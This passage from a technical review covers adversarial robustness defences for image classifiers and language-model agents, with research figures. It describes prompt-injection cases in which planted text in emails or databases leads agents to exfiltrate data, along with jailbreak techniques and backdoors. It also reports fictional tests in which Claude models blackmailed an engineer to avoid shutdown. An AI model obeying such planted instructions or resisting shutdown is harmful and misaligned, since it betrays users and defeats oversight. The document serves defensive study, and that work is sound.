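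Another weakness is that the defender has to choose one noise level for all images. In the 2022 ImageNet experiment, σ = 0.25 gave 71.1% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 but 0% at 1.0. With σ = 1.0, the figures were 50.0% and 42.0%. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) builds on the diffusion denoiser but does not use one noise level for all images.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) keeps the published classifier and changes the denoising process. In its ImageNet tests, voting among five denoised versions for each draw of the protective noise raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. Voting helped certification by making the classifier more consistent on easy images.

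### Purification without a proof

Diffusion purification uses the same ingredients, but it usually cleans and classifies each image only once. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure. It adds a moderate amount of noise to the image, uses a diffusion model to regenerate a clean image in many small steps, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

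Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones. This is a reason to expect purification to help, but it doesn't guarantee that the classifier will label any particular image correctly.

In the first results on CIFAR-10, DiffPure with a WideResNet-28-10 had 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Its robust accuracy was over 5 points higher than that of the best network of the same design adversarially trained without extra data. On ImageNet at 4/255, robust accuracy was 40.93% to 44.39%, depending on the classifier. DiffPure also seemed to solve the problem of unforeseen attacks. In another CIFAR-10 test, it kept 55.0% accuracy under a warping attack, compared with 4.8% for a network trained on ℓ∞ attacks.

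These figures depended on the quality of the attacker's gradients. Computing the gradient through dozens of denoising steps takes a great deal of memory, so Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. Small numerical errors can make the result inaccurate. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead computed gradients directly through a shortened version of the process with fewer denoising steps. They then tried the resulting images on the full defence:

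| Attack on DiffPure, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Gradients | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, original evaluation | adjoint method | 70.64% |
| PGD with averaging | adjoint method | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack | shortened process | 63.60% |
| PGD with averaging | shortened process | 46.84% |

The last figure is lower than that of the 2019 TRADES network. A similar defence called GDMP fell from 75.59% to 24.06%.

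Later evaluations that computed gradients through the whole process reached the same conclusion. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) found both defences weaker than their inventors had claimed. In *ADBM* (2024), DiffPure's robust accuracy ranged from 42.16% to 49.02% as the amount of noise increased, while clean accuracy fell from 92.38% to 87.89%. By July 2026, *AMRM-Pure* (2026) was testing a new purifier with 200 steps of PGD, 20 random draws and exact gradients, because AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of such defences.

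### Retrying, and attacking the purifier

Even these figures assume that the attacker gets one try. DiffPure draws new noise every time, so the same attacked image may fail on one try and succeed on another. An image that fools the classifier in 10% of purifications will usually count as a failed attack in a single test, but it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *DiffHammer* that single tests understate this risk.

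*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) also corrected errors in earlier gradient code, such as too few random draws and mismatched time steps. Robust accuracy fell below 17.19% when a single failure among several purifications counted as a success for the attacker. This measure is harsh, since random purification sometimes causes errors on clean images too, but it is the right one for a spam filter or any other system that lets people resubmit.

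Purification fails because the diffusion model, which is meant to turn any image back into a natural one, is itself a neural network that can also be attacked. An attacker who follows gradients through it can make it generate a picture that the classifier gets wrong.

Taking a majority vote over several purified copies restored part of the robustness against norm-bounded attacks. Kassis and colleagues then designed smooth perturbations that change neighbouring pixels together and reduced robustness to about 0% even with voting. They distinguish these attacks from norm-bounded ones, so the result isn't directly comparable with the figures at 8/255. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, still describes DiffPure as the standard diffusion defence for images but notes that adaptive attacks break it.

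An attacker can steer the denoiser in randomized smoothing too. The certificate still holds because it allows for the worst possible behaviour of the denoiser and classifier together, and because it is based on enough votes to establish how large the majority is. DiffPure could be certified in the same way, but the certificate would not be useful against ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure adds noise with a standard deviation of roughly 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, while such an attack can have an ℓ2 size of 1.74, about ten times as large. Even 100,000 unanimous votes would certify robustness only to ℓ2 changes of up to 3.8 standard deviations.

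### Does random noise count as an attack?

Training on random noise isn't adversarial training in the usual sense, because the noise is drawn independently of the model and the label, not chosen to do the most damage. It also doesn't produce much robustness by itself, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with handwritten digits. The protection comes from a majority vote over the classifier's predictions on many noisy copies of the input, and training on noise only makes the majority larger.

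The 2022 system's classifier had no special training on noise, and its diffusion model learned to remove noise in order to generate pictures. The system's 71.1% is therefore even clearer evidence that proven robustness to small ℓ2 changes is possible without training on attacks. But both parts had learned from large image collections, and the extra data matters. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 63.0% with a classifier pretrained on a larger collection and 55.7% with one trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Fine-tuning the second classifier on denoised images, still without attacks, raised its certified accuracy to 63.8%.

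### What a certificate leaves unprotected

A certificate shows that the classifier's answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. If the smoothed classifier confidently labels a wolf as a dog, the label "dog" can be certified. Researchers can exclude wrong answers when they count certificates because they know the test labels, but a user with a new photograph doesn't know the correct label.

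The radius also excludes many changes that people would hardly notice. Brightening every value in an ImageNet picture by 1% of the full range has an ℓ2 size of about 3.9, more than the largest radius in the table. The classifier may well handle this change, but the certificate doesn't cover it. Rotations, warping and added snowflakes usually have a much larger ℓ2 size. Kassis and colleagues make the same objection to certified versions of purification, and also object to the amount of computation they need.

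An attacker may also aim only to make the classifier abstain. A change almost as large as the certified radius can make the vote nearly even, so that a classifier using a limited number of noisy copies abstains. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the correct class keeps a clear lead.

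## Can a language model resist attacks without being trained on them?

The certificates for images depend on a small perturbation budget, which text doesn't have. But a language model can reason in writing before it answers, and it often runs inside a program that can distinguish the user's text from text in a stranger's email. Researchers have used both facts to make models harder to attack without training them on attacks. In related work, researchers have trained models on the principles behind good behaviour, though the main study involved no attackers.

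| Approach | What the model learns from | What the model must recognise | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | ordinary training, including safety training | that a text is an attack or a request breaks a rule | none |
| Marking data inside the model | ordinary instructions and answers | nothing about where a text came from, because the program marks it | none |
| A plan fixed in advance | ordinary training | nothing | hostile text can't add actions to the plan |
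| Training on principles | ethical advice, documents and stories | that a situation calls for those principles | none |

### More time to reason

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can make them write more or fewer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning makes attacks fail. They used OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which had ordinary safety training but had not been trained against the attacks in the study. They changed only the amount of reasoning and didn't tell the models what kind of attack to expect.

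Many of the tests used arithmetic, where nobody can dispute the right answer. The prompt told the model to ignore any text between two markers and then asked a question such as 72 × 77. The attacker could write anything between the markers, and tried to make the model answer 42, or the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. The main attacks were:

- filling the space with many examples in which the answer is the one the attacker wants;
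- letting another language model write the attack, with up to 25 tries and feedback on each failure;
- replacing the attacker's text with lists of numbers, called soft tokens, and optimising them by gradient descent, which requires the model's weights.

For a given length of attack, the first attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when the researchers planted instructions in web pages that the model had to read. Occasionally a little more reasoning helped the attacker at first, probably because the model needs some reasoning to do what the attacker wants, such as multiplying its answer by seven.

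Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. This gain is similar in size to the doubled search time that Ziegler and colleagues got from adversarial training, but people still succeeded at every level.

Longer reasoning didn't help when the rules were unclear. For example, a model that refused to explain how to plagiarise without getting caught would describe how people had done it in the past, and it's debatable whether that answer breaks a rule. An attacking model that could reword requests in this way succeeded within a few tries at every level of reasoning. Attacks with soft tokens also succeeded nearly every time when the attacker could use enough tokens and their size wasn't limited.

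Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason much less than usual, which made other attacks more effective. More reasoning helps on average, but not in every case. At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of reasoning chains than in chains of median length, apparently because the model got stuck in unproductive loops.

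Zaremba and colleagues write that a model can respond safely only if it can tell the parts of its input apart, clear rules exist, and it knows those rules and can apply them to unfamiliar cases. Their results concern only the last of these requirements. In the arithmetic tests, the prompt met the others by marking the untrusted text and stating the rule, which is more help than a real email assistant gets.

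Later tests support the main finding but narrow it. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 also benefit from longer reasoning. But if the attacker can read the intermediate steps, longer reasoning consistently makes the models less robust, because more steps give the model more chances to write something harmful.

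*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested harmful requests split into pieces that the model must combine. With the shortest prompts, the share of safe responses rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 91% at medium effort, but only to 92% at high effort. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning improves robustness more in models that are already robust, for example from training on attacks. Reasoning may therefore work better as an addition to adversarial training than as a replacement.

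### Marking data inside the model

Telling instructions from data is hard for a language model partly because a word gets the same embedding, or initial list of numbers, whoever wrote it. "Delete" has the same embedding in the user's request as in a stranger's email, so the model has to work out from context which one to follow.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives a token different embeddings depending on whether it is an instruction or data. The surrounding program labels each token, and the model rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees. It takes the numbers in pairs and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a), so an embedding of (3, 1, −2, 4) becomes (−1, 3, −4, −2). The rotation preserves the lengths of the data embeddings and the angles between them, so words in the data keep their relationships to one another.

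Zverev and colleagues added the rotation to six pretrained models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on about 52,000 ordinary instructions and answers. Unlike StruQ and SecAlign, this method doesn't need planted instructions in its training data. For comparison, they trained the same models without the rotation, using special markers and a written explanation to separate instructions from data.

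The rotation lowered the average success rate of planted instructions from 14.7% to 4.9% on the text version of the BIPIA benchmark, and from 15.3% to 8.8% on the code version. On two tests based on StruQ, the rate fell from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%. Most models lost little or no usefulness. The gains were smaller against attacks written by the user, at about 9 percentage points on two benchmarks and 3 or less on two others.

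The averages hide large differences between models. On the first StruQ test, the rate fell from 33.4% to 9.6% for Mistral 7B but only from 43.3% to 41.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. On the second test, the rate rose from 45.3% to 50.2% for Llama 2 7B.

There is good evidence that the rotation itself causes the improvement. When Zverev and colleagues gave the planted instructions ordinary embeddings instead of rotated ones, the model followed them almost twice as often. They also found that, in Llama 3.1 8B, internal activity associated with instructions appeared on 39% of the planted tokens in the ordinary model and on 15% in the rotated one.

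The rotation marks which text is data, but nothing forces the model to ignore instructions in that text. The tests also used existing collections of attacks and a single exchange with the model, so an adaptive attacker would probably succeed more often than these attacks did.

### Fixing the plan before reading the data

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. They assumed that hostile text will sometimes fool a model, and designed the system to limit the damage when it does. CaMeL uses two language models and an interpreter, which is an ordinary program that carries out a plan. For example, a user might ask, "Find the address in Bob's last email and write to it that I'll be at the meeting."

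1. The planning model sees only this request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the email, has the other model extract an address, and sends "I'll be at the meeting" to that address.
2. The interpreter runs the program and fetches the email. The planning model never sees it.
3. The other model, which is quarantined and has no tools, reads the email and returns Bob's address.
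4. The interpreter stores the address with a tag recording that it came from the email.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. The policy might require the subject and text to come from a trusted source. They do here, so the message goes out.

Suppose an attacker adds a line to Bob's email with an instruction to forward all the user's invoices. An ordinary agent might forward them. In CaMeL, the line may corrupt the quarantined model's output, but that model can't open or send anything, and no step in the plan uses the invoices.

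The attacker may still be able to make the quarantined model return the wrong address. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that separating the two models protects the choice of actions but not the data passed to a tool, which is why CaMeL tags each value. A stricter policy could block messages to an address taken from an untrusted email. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) proved for a formal version of such a system that changes to untrusted data can't affect any value that passes the check for trusted values.

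*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's basic guarantee control-flow integrity, which means that only the user's request and other trusted information can determine the plan. Untrusted data can still select between branches already in the plan. For example, if the plan is to delete a calendar entry when Bob cancels the meeting, a forged cancellation will get the entry deleted. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the content is correct, so an attacker can still cause a false summary.

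CaMeL's implementation also has gaps. Garby and colleagues found that its interpreter can miss some indirect effects of untrusted data. For example, a program might set a value to "no" and change it to "yes" only if an email contains the word "urgent". If the word is absent, the value stays "no" and can keep its trusted tag, even though the email determined it.

### What the guarantee costs

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested CaMeL on 57 AgentDojo tasks covering banking, the messaging service Slack and travel. They attacked it with injections that a language model rewrote over six rounds. The model's only feedback was how often each version had worked.

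| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack succeeds, no defence | Attack succeeds, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, but agents using it completed 25 to 51 percentage points fewer tasks when there was no attack. Adversarial training with PIPETTE lowered task completion on AgentDojo by about one point at most, but it was tested on other models and offers no guarantee against attacks. Claude Haiku 4.5 already resisted nearly all these attacks without CaMeL, so adding it prevented very few more and lowered task completion by 30 points.

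Stronger models seem to lose less performance with CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, tested the defense on industrial maintenance tasks shared among several agents. Task success fell by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Most of the failures examined occurred because CaMeL must commit to a plan before seeing the data. An ordinary agent can change course after seeing a search result, whereas CaMeL can only follow branches that the planning model wrote in advance. Some requests can't work at all under this rule, such as an AgentDojo task that asks the agent to do everything on a web page's to-do list. The planning model can't include those actions because it hasn't read the page, and CaMeL is designed to prevent the agent from carrying out whatever the page says.

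*ToolFence* (2026) points out that CaMeL is also slow, because a task may require writing a program, rewriting it after errors and making extra calls to the quarantined model.

### Where the protection ends

The guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each of them uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with a coordinating agent, a database agent and a messaging agent. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and the database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating and database agents treated the database's contents as untrusted. But the coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planning model trusted the whole request and added a step that emailed the outsider.

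Multi-CaMeL passes instructions and data between agents separately and keeps tool data out of the instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were the benchmark's own, so these results are weak evidence of robustness to adaptive attackers. The argument that untrusted text can no longer reach a planner is stronger evidence.

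A partial version of CaMeL may not give the same protection. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified control, adapted from CaMeL, that checks an agent's shell commands against a policy based on the user's request. The control did not measurably reduce attack success. This result applies only to the adaptation, not to the full system.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) studies a simpler rule, under which an agent permanently loses access to certain tools as soon as it reads anything untrusted. The agent must also follow a plan made beforehand. Dongol compares it with an imaginary agent that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys planted instructions. The real agent counts as secure if its messages reveal nothing to an attacker that the imaginary agent's messages wouldn't.

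Dongol proved that the rule achieves this if it removes every tool that a planted instruction could use, and a computer checked every step of the proof. The proof covers any text the attacker might write, but it assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single action and that the user's secrets don't affect when the model follows these instructions.

Restricting what an assistant can do again makes it less useful. An assistant that loses its email tool after reading a message can summarise the message but can't reply to it. An agent that isn't allowed to take any action would also count as secure.

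### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

Developers can also try to train a model to behave well in situations nobody anticipated. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They put the models in fictional dilemmas where the model could achieve a goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nobody searched for inputs that would make the trained models fail, so the study measures misbehaviour rather than resistance to an optimising attacker.

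The first remedy was training on cases similar to the test, much as adversarial training uses attacks. The alternative was a set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over three kinds of dilemma:

| Additional training | Tokens of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
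| Cases like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more cases | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice worked as well as 28 times as much text about cases like the test, even though the advice never placed the model itself in a dilemma. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

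The two kinds of training looked equally good on the original test but differed more in a separate automated audit, which covered a wider range of behaviour. Training on cases like the test did not improve the audit results, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. These texts didn't resemble the test dilemmas, yet a large set of them reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

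In related work, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended principles before the usual fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on the documents. This suggests that such documents affect what a model learns from later examples, not only how it behaves in one test.

Training on cases like the test fails much as adversarial training fails against new kinds of attack. Training on reasons may therefore also carry over better to new attacks, but testing that would require jailbreaks designed for the trained model. Even a model with good principles can be deceived about who is asking or what a request is for. Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow weakness, such as susceptibility to a specific jailbreak.

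## Is it easier to detect an attack than to answer correctly in spite of it?

Adversarial training, denoising and CaMeL all aim at mitigation, which means giving the right answer on an attacked input. The alternative is detection, which lets the system reject or flag the input. For image classifiers, detection is almost as hard as mitigation, at least in theory, even though it doesn't require finding the right answer. For tasks with many acceptable answers, mitigation is sometimes possible when detection isn't.

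### What rejection costs an email assistant

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a delivery date in an email thread, and someone on the thread has planted an instruction to forward the user's contacts. A detector that rejects the thread stops the attack, but the user doesn't get the date.

Automatic rejection also gives attackers a way to suppress information. Someone who wants to hide the delivery date can plant an obvious instruction so that the detector rejects the whole thread. Removing only the planted line would avoid this, but the system would have to separate that line from the text the user needs, which is much of what mitigation involves.

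### Turning a detector into a classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) counts a detector as robust on an image if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within a budget ε. Rejecting the clean image counts as an error, so a detector can't succeed by rejecting everything. Tramèr proves that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust on the same images up to ε/2.

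Take a detector that is robust up to 8/255, and an image that an attacker has changed by at most 4/255. The new classifier works like this:

1. Run the detector on the attacked image. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within 4/255 of the attacked one for an image that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

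If the detector accepts the attacked image, its label must be right, because the image is within 8/255 of the clean one. If the detector rejects it, the search will find an image that the detector accepts, because the clean image is within 4/255 of the attacked one and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image first, but that image is at most 4/255 from the attacked one and therefore at most 8/255 from the clean one, so the detector must label it correctly too. The classifier has to guess only on images where the detector wasn't robust.

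The same reasoning applies to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender writes "no" as 000 and "yes" as 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped digits, since two flips never turn one message into the other. If at most one digit flips, the receiver can also correct the error, because 010 is closer to 000 than to 111.

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 yields a detector robust up to ε. The detector accepts an image only if the classifier gives the same label to everything within ε/2 of it. If an attacked image passes this test, it has the same label as the point halfway between it and the clean image. That label must be correct because the halfway point is within ε/2 of the clean image, where the classifier is robust. However, the detector rejects clean images near a decision boundary, so its clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

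### Why the missing efficiency matters

The new classifier is impractical because it has to search every image within 4/255, and there is no known way to do that reliably in a reasonable time when the detector is a neural network. A good detector could therefore exist without yielding a good classifier that is fast enough to use, so detection could still be the easier problem in practice.

Tramèr doubts that this loophole is large. Robust classifiers seem to be limited more by data than by computation. Adversarially trained networks can already fit the whole CIFAR-10 training set under attack, and Schmidt and colleagues proved a lower limit on the number of training images that holds however much computation the learner uses. The classifier built from a detector needs no more data than the detector did. So a claim of 90% robust accuracy for a detector at 8/255 should be as surprising as the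 same claim for a classifier at 4/255, where the best figure without extra data was about 79% at the time. This is a judgement about the field rather than part of the proof, and Tramèr accepts that nobody knows whether slower computation could increase robustness.

Some limits on classifiers also apply to detectors. In the task from Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.06. Tramèr's theorem implies the same limit for a detector at a budget of 0.12. The detector can't avoid this limit by rejecting every ambiguous example, because about 5% of clean examples are also ambiguous and rejecting those would lower its clean accuracy.

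### Detectors that were too good to be true

The theorem gives a quick check on new detectors. Tramèr took 14 published ones and compared the robust accuracy that each claimed with that of the best known classifier at half the budget. These are some of the comparisons:

| Dataset | Detector's budget | Detector's claimed accuracy | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.2 in ℓ2 | at least 99% | 72% |
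| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 in ℓ2 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.0 in ℓ2 | at least 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 in ℓ∞ | at least 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26/255 in ℓ∞ | at least 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet | 10/255 in ℓ∞ | at least 76% | 30% |

The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far better than any that existed, but none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Most tested only fixed attacks not adapted to the detector.

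The detector in the third row did face adaptive attacks, but its paper also reports good results on MNIST at an ℓ2 budget of 8.9. That is much more than the average distance from one digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could turn a 3 into a real 8. No detector can resist that, so the attack in the original test must have been too weak.

Stronger attacks had already broken several of these detectors. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detection methods and found that many failed even when the attacker didn't know about them. Tramèr's check is useful because it can cast doubt on a detector before anyone has designed an attack against it.

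Defences with mathematical proofs of robustness fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier that Tramèr considered had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A certified detector had 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. In these cases, the option to reject inputs allowed a budget about twice as large at similar robust accuracy.

The proof needs a measure of distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third input is never shorter than the direct distance between two inputs. The size of a sticker on a road sign doesn't satisfy this, and text has no natural distance, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to language models.

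### A game between a trainer and an attacker

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, dropped the perturbation budget and let the attacker send any input. Their game has three rounds:

1. The defender trains a model and sends it to the attacker, but may keep some information private.
2. The attacker studies the model and sends back an input.
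3. The defender responds to that input.

In defence by detection, the defender only decides whether to flag the input, and wins if the model's answer is right or it flags the input. In defence by mitigation, the defender also computes a new answer, and wins if that answer is right or it flags the input. In both cases, the model must be accurate on natural inputs and the defender must rarely flag them. The attacker and the defender both have limited computing time, and each has fewer examples during the game than the defender had for training.

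Gluch and Goldwasser proved that for classification, a defence by detection exists exactly when a defence by mitigation does. Turning detection into mitigation takes no extra work, since the defender can return the model's own answer along with the flag. To turn mitigation into detection, the defender computes the mitigated answer and raises the flag if it differs from the model's. If the model is wrong and the mitigated answer is right, the two differ. On natural inputs both are usually right, and they then agree because each input has only one right answer. Unlike Tramèr's construction, this one is fast.

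However, their definition of mitigation lets the defender flag an input instead of answering. An assistant that flags every attacked email would satisfy the definition, but the user still wouldn't get the delivery date. Tramèr's theorem is stronger on this point because the classifier it produces never rejects an input.

The comparison also fails when there are many right answers. Two good summaries of the same email almost always differ, so a detector that flagged every difference would flag nearly every email.

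### A task where only mitigation works

Gluch and Goldwasser invented a generative task to prove that detecting an attack and answering correctly in spite of it can differ in difficulty. Each training example contains a digital signature that nobody can forge, so the only way to get more signatures is to collect more examples. An input at level k carries a short proof that its maker had k different signatures. A correct answer has the same form as an input but must reach at least level k + √k.

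If the defender trains a model on 10,000 examples, the model can give correct answers only up to roughly level 10,000, because it has no more signatures to draw on. The attacker starts with an easy input and feeds each answer back in as the next input. An input at level 100 gets an answer at level 110, the next answer is at about 120, and after roughly 200 calls the attacker has an input that the model can't answer. The attacker needs hardly any examples of their own.

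Nearly all natural inputs are at low levels, so the high level would normally reveal the attack. But half of the natural inputs in this task are encrypted in a way that lets the model compute an encrypted answer without decrypting them. The attacker encrypts the hard input, and the detector can't distinguish it from an ordinary encrypted one. To match the natural mixture, the attacker sends an ordinary unencrypted input half of the time. Giving the detector many more examples doesn't help.

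The defender can still mitigate an attack without learning whether the input was one. After the input arrives, the defender collects a few hundred more signatures, which are enough to answer anything the attacker could have extracted from the model.

The defender wins by withholding the extra examples from the attacker. It could even have received them during training, provided that the attacker never saw a model that used them. Gluch and Goldwasser compare this to using more computation when answering, as in Zaremba and colleagues' experiments with longer reasoning. But the task is artificial and the proof relies on several advanced cryptographic tools, so the result is not evidence that summarising emails is a task of this kind.

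### What changed in the 2026 revision

Gluch and Goldwasser posted the first version in April 2025 and a second in July. A revision of October 2026 has a new title and considerably more results:

| Result | 2025 versions | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| For classification, mitigation gives no advantage over detection | yes | yes, with new definitions |
| A generative task where the defender needs extra data | yes | yes |
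| A generative task where the defender needs extra computing time | no | yes |
| Every learnable yes-or-no task has either a transferable attack or a defence | no | yes |
| A generative task where neither exists, within similar limits on computation | no | yes |

The new generative task replaces signatures with the steps of a long calculation that parallel computing can't speed up much. Each input records how many steps its maker has completed, and the defender answers by continuing from there. This task is closer to extra reasoning than the signature task, because the defender needs time instead of data.

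A transferable attack (fourth row) produces inputs that every defender below a certain size mostly gets wrong and can't tell from natural ones, even though the attacker never saw the defender's model. The theorem has a gap because the winning side may need about the square of the other side's computation.

The revision also relaxes the definition of detection. The 2025 version requires that the defender rarely flag natural inputs, while the newer one requires only that it flag attacked and natural inputs at different rates. Depending on the chosen parameters, a rule that flags 30% of natural inputs and 60% of attacked ones could count as detection, though few users would accept that many false alarms.

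### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Mitigation without detection also works against some undetectable backdoors that a dishonest trainer can plant. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare it to handwashing, which removes germs without having to find them.

*Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of lecture notes for an MIT course, explains the idea with a faulty calculator. To add 47 and 85, the user picks a random number such as 300, computes 47 + 300 = 347 and 85 − 300 = −215, and adds the two results. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer. If the calculator fails on a random 15% of its inputs, all three operations in an attempt are right about 61% of the time, so the correct sum is the most common answer over many attempts.

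An attacker would choose the errors deliberately, so the defender needs a method whose queries the attacker can't predict. Suppose the right answer to an input (a, b) is 3a + 5b + 2, in arithmetic that starts again at 0 after 100. The defender knows that the rule is linear but not what the coefficients are. At the input (10, 20) the right answer is 31, but the backdoored model gives 77. The defender picks a random direction, say (40, 7), and takes one and two steps from the input:

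- at (50, 27), the model answers 85;
- at (90, 34), it answers 38.

On a straight line, the value at the start is twice the first answer minus the second, so 170 − 38 = 132, which wraps round to 31.

Each of the two points, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the input space, so if the attacker has corrupted 1% of all inputs, both answers are right at least 98% of the time. Repeating the procedure makes an error very unlikely. Randomized smoothing lacks this protection because it queries the model only at points near the input, and an attacker can corrupt that whole neighbourhood without noticeably lowering the model's average accuracy.

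The method requires the model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a small set of trusted examples. It also requires the true answers to follow, or nearly follow, a known kind of simple rule. Goldwasser and colleagues cover linear functions, polynomials and some yes-or-no rules, such as shallow decision trees.

With real numbers, the method also magnifies errors. In the basic linear version, guaranteeing an answer to within δ requires a model accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of input values. For n = 1,000, the model has to be 20,000 times as precise as the final answer. Nobody knows whether photographs or language have structure that would allow this, and Alam and Saalmann list language as an open question.

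These results don't contradict the equivalence for classification, because the equivalence assumes an honest trainer. "Undetectable" also has a different meaning here, since it describes a backdoor that nobody can find by testing or inspecting the model. A defender can still compare the corrected answer with the model's own once a suspicious input arrives.

### Safety classifiers around language models

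Detection has less of a downside against jailbreaks, because the model should refuse them anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes training the model to behave well as the first line of defence, though not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. Developers of the most capable models now routinely add separate classifiers that check requests and responses.

Checking a response for content the model should have refused to write is easier than detecting adversarial images, because the classifier doesn't have to recognise the attack. A response that is useful to the attacker will usually contain such content, although the attacker can try to disguise it.

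The main drawbacks are false alarms and extra computation. In tests for *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's system raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic also offered rewards to people who could break the system, and participants found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works across many harmful requests.

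*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes a two-stage successor. A very small classifier monitors every conversation by reading the model's internal activity, and a larger classifier serves as the second stage. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic and added 3.5% as much computation as the earlier system did. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no single attack got the system to answer all eight test questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. Red-teaming is a stronger test than a fixed list of attacks, but it doesn't show whether the system would withstand attacks that the testers didn't think of.

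False-alarm rates from other tests vary widely:

- *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives 0.01% for the best of its classifiers on harmless responses.
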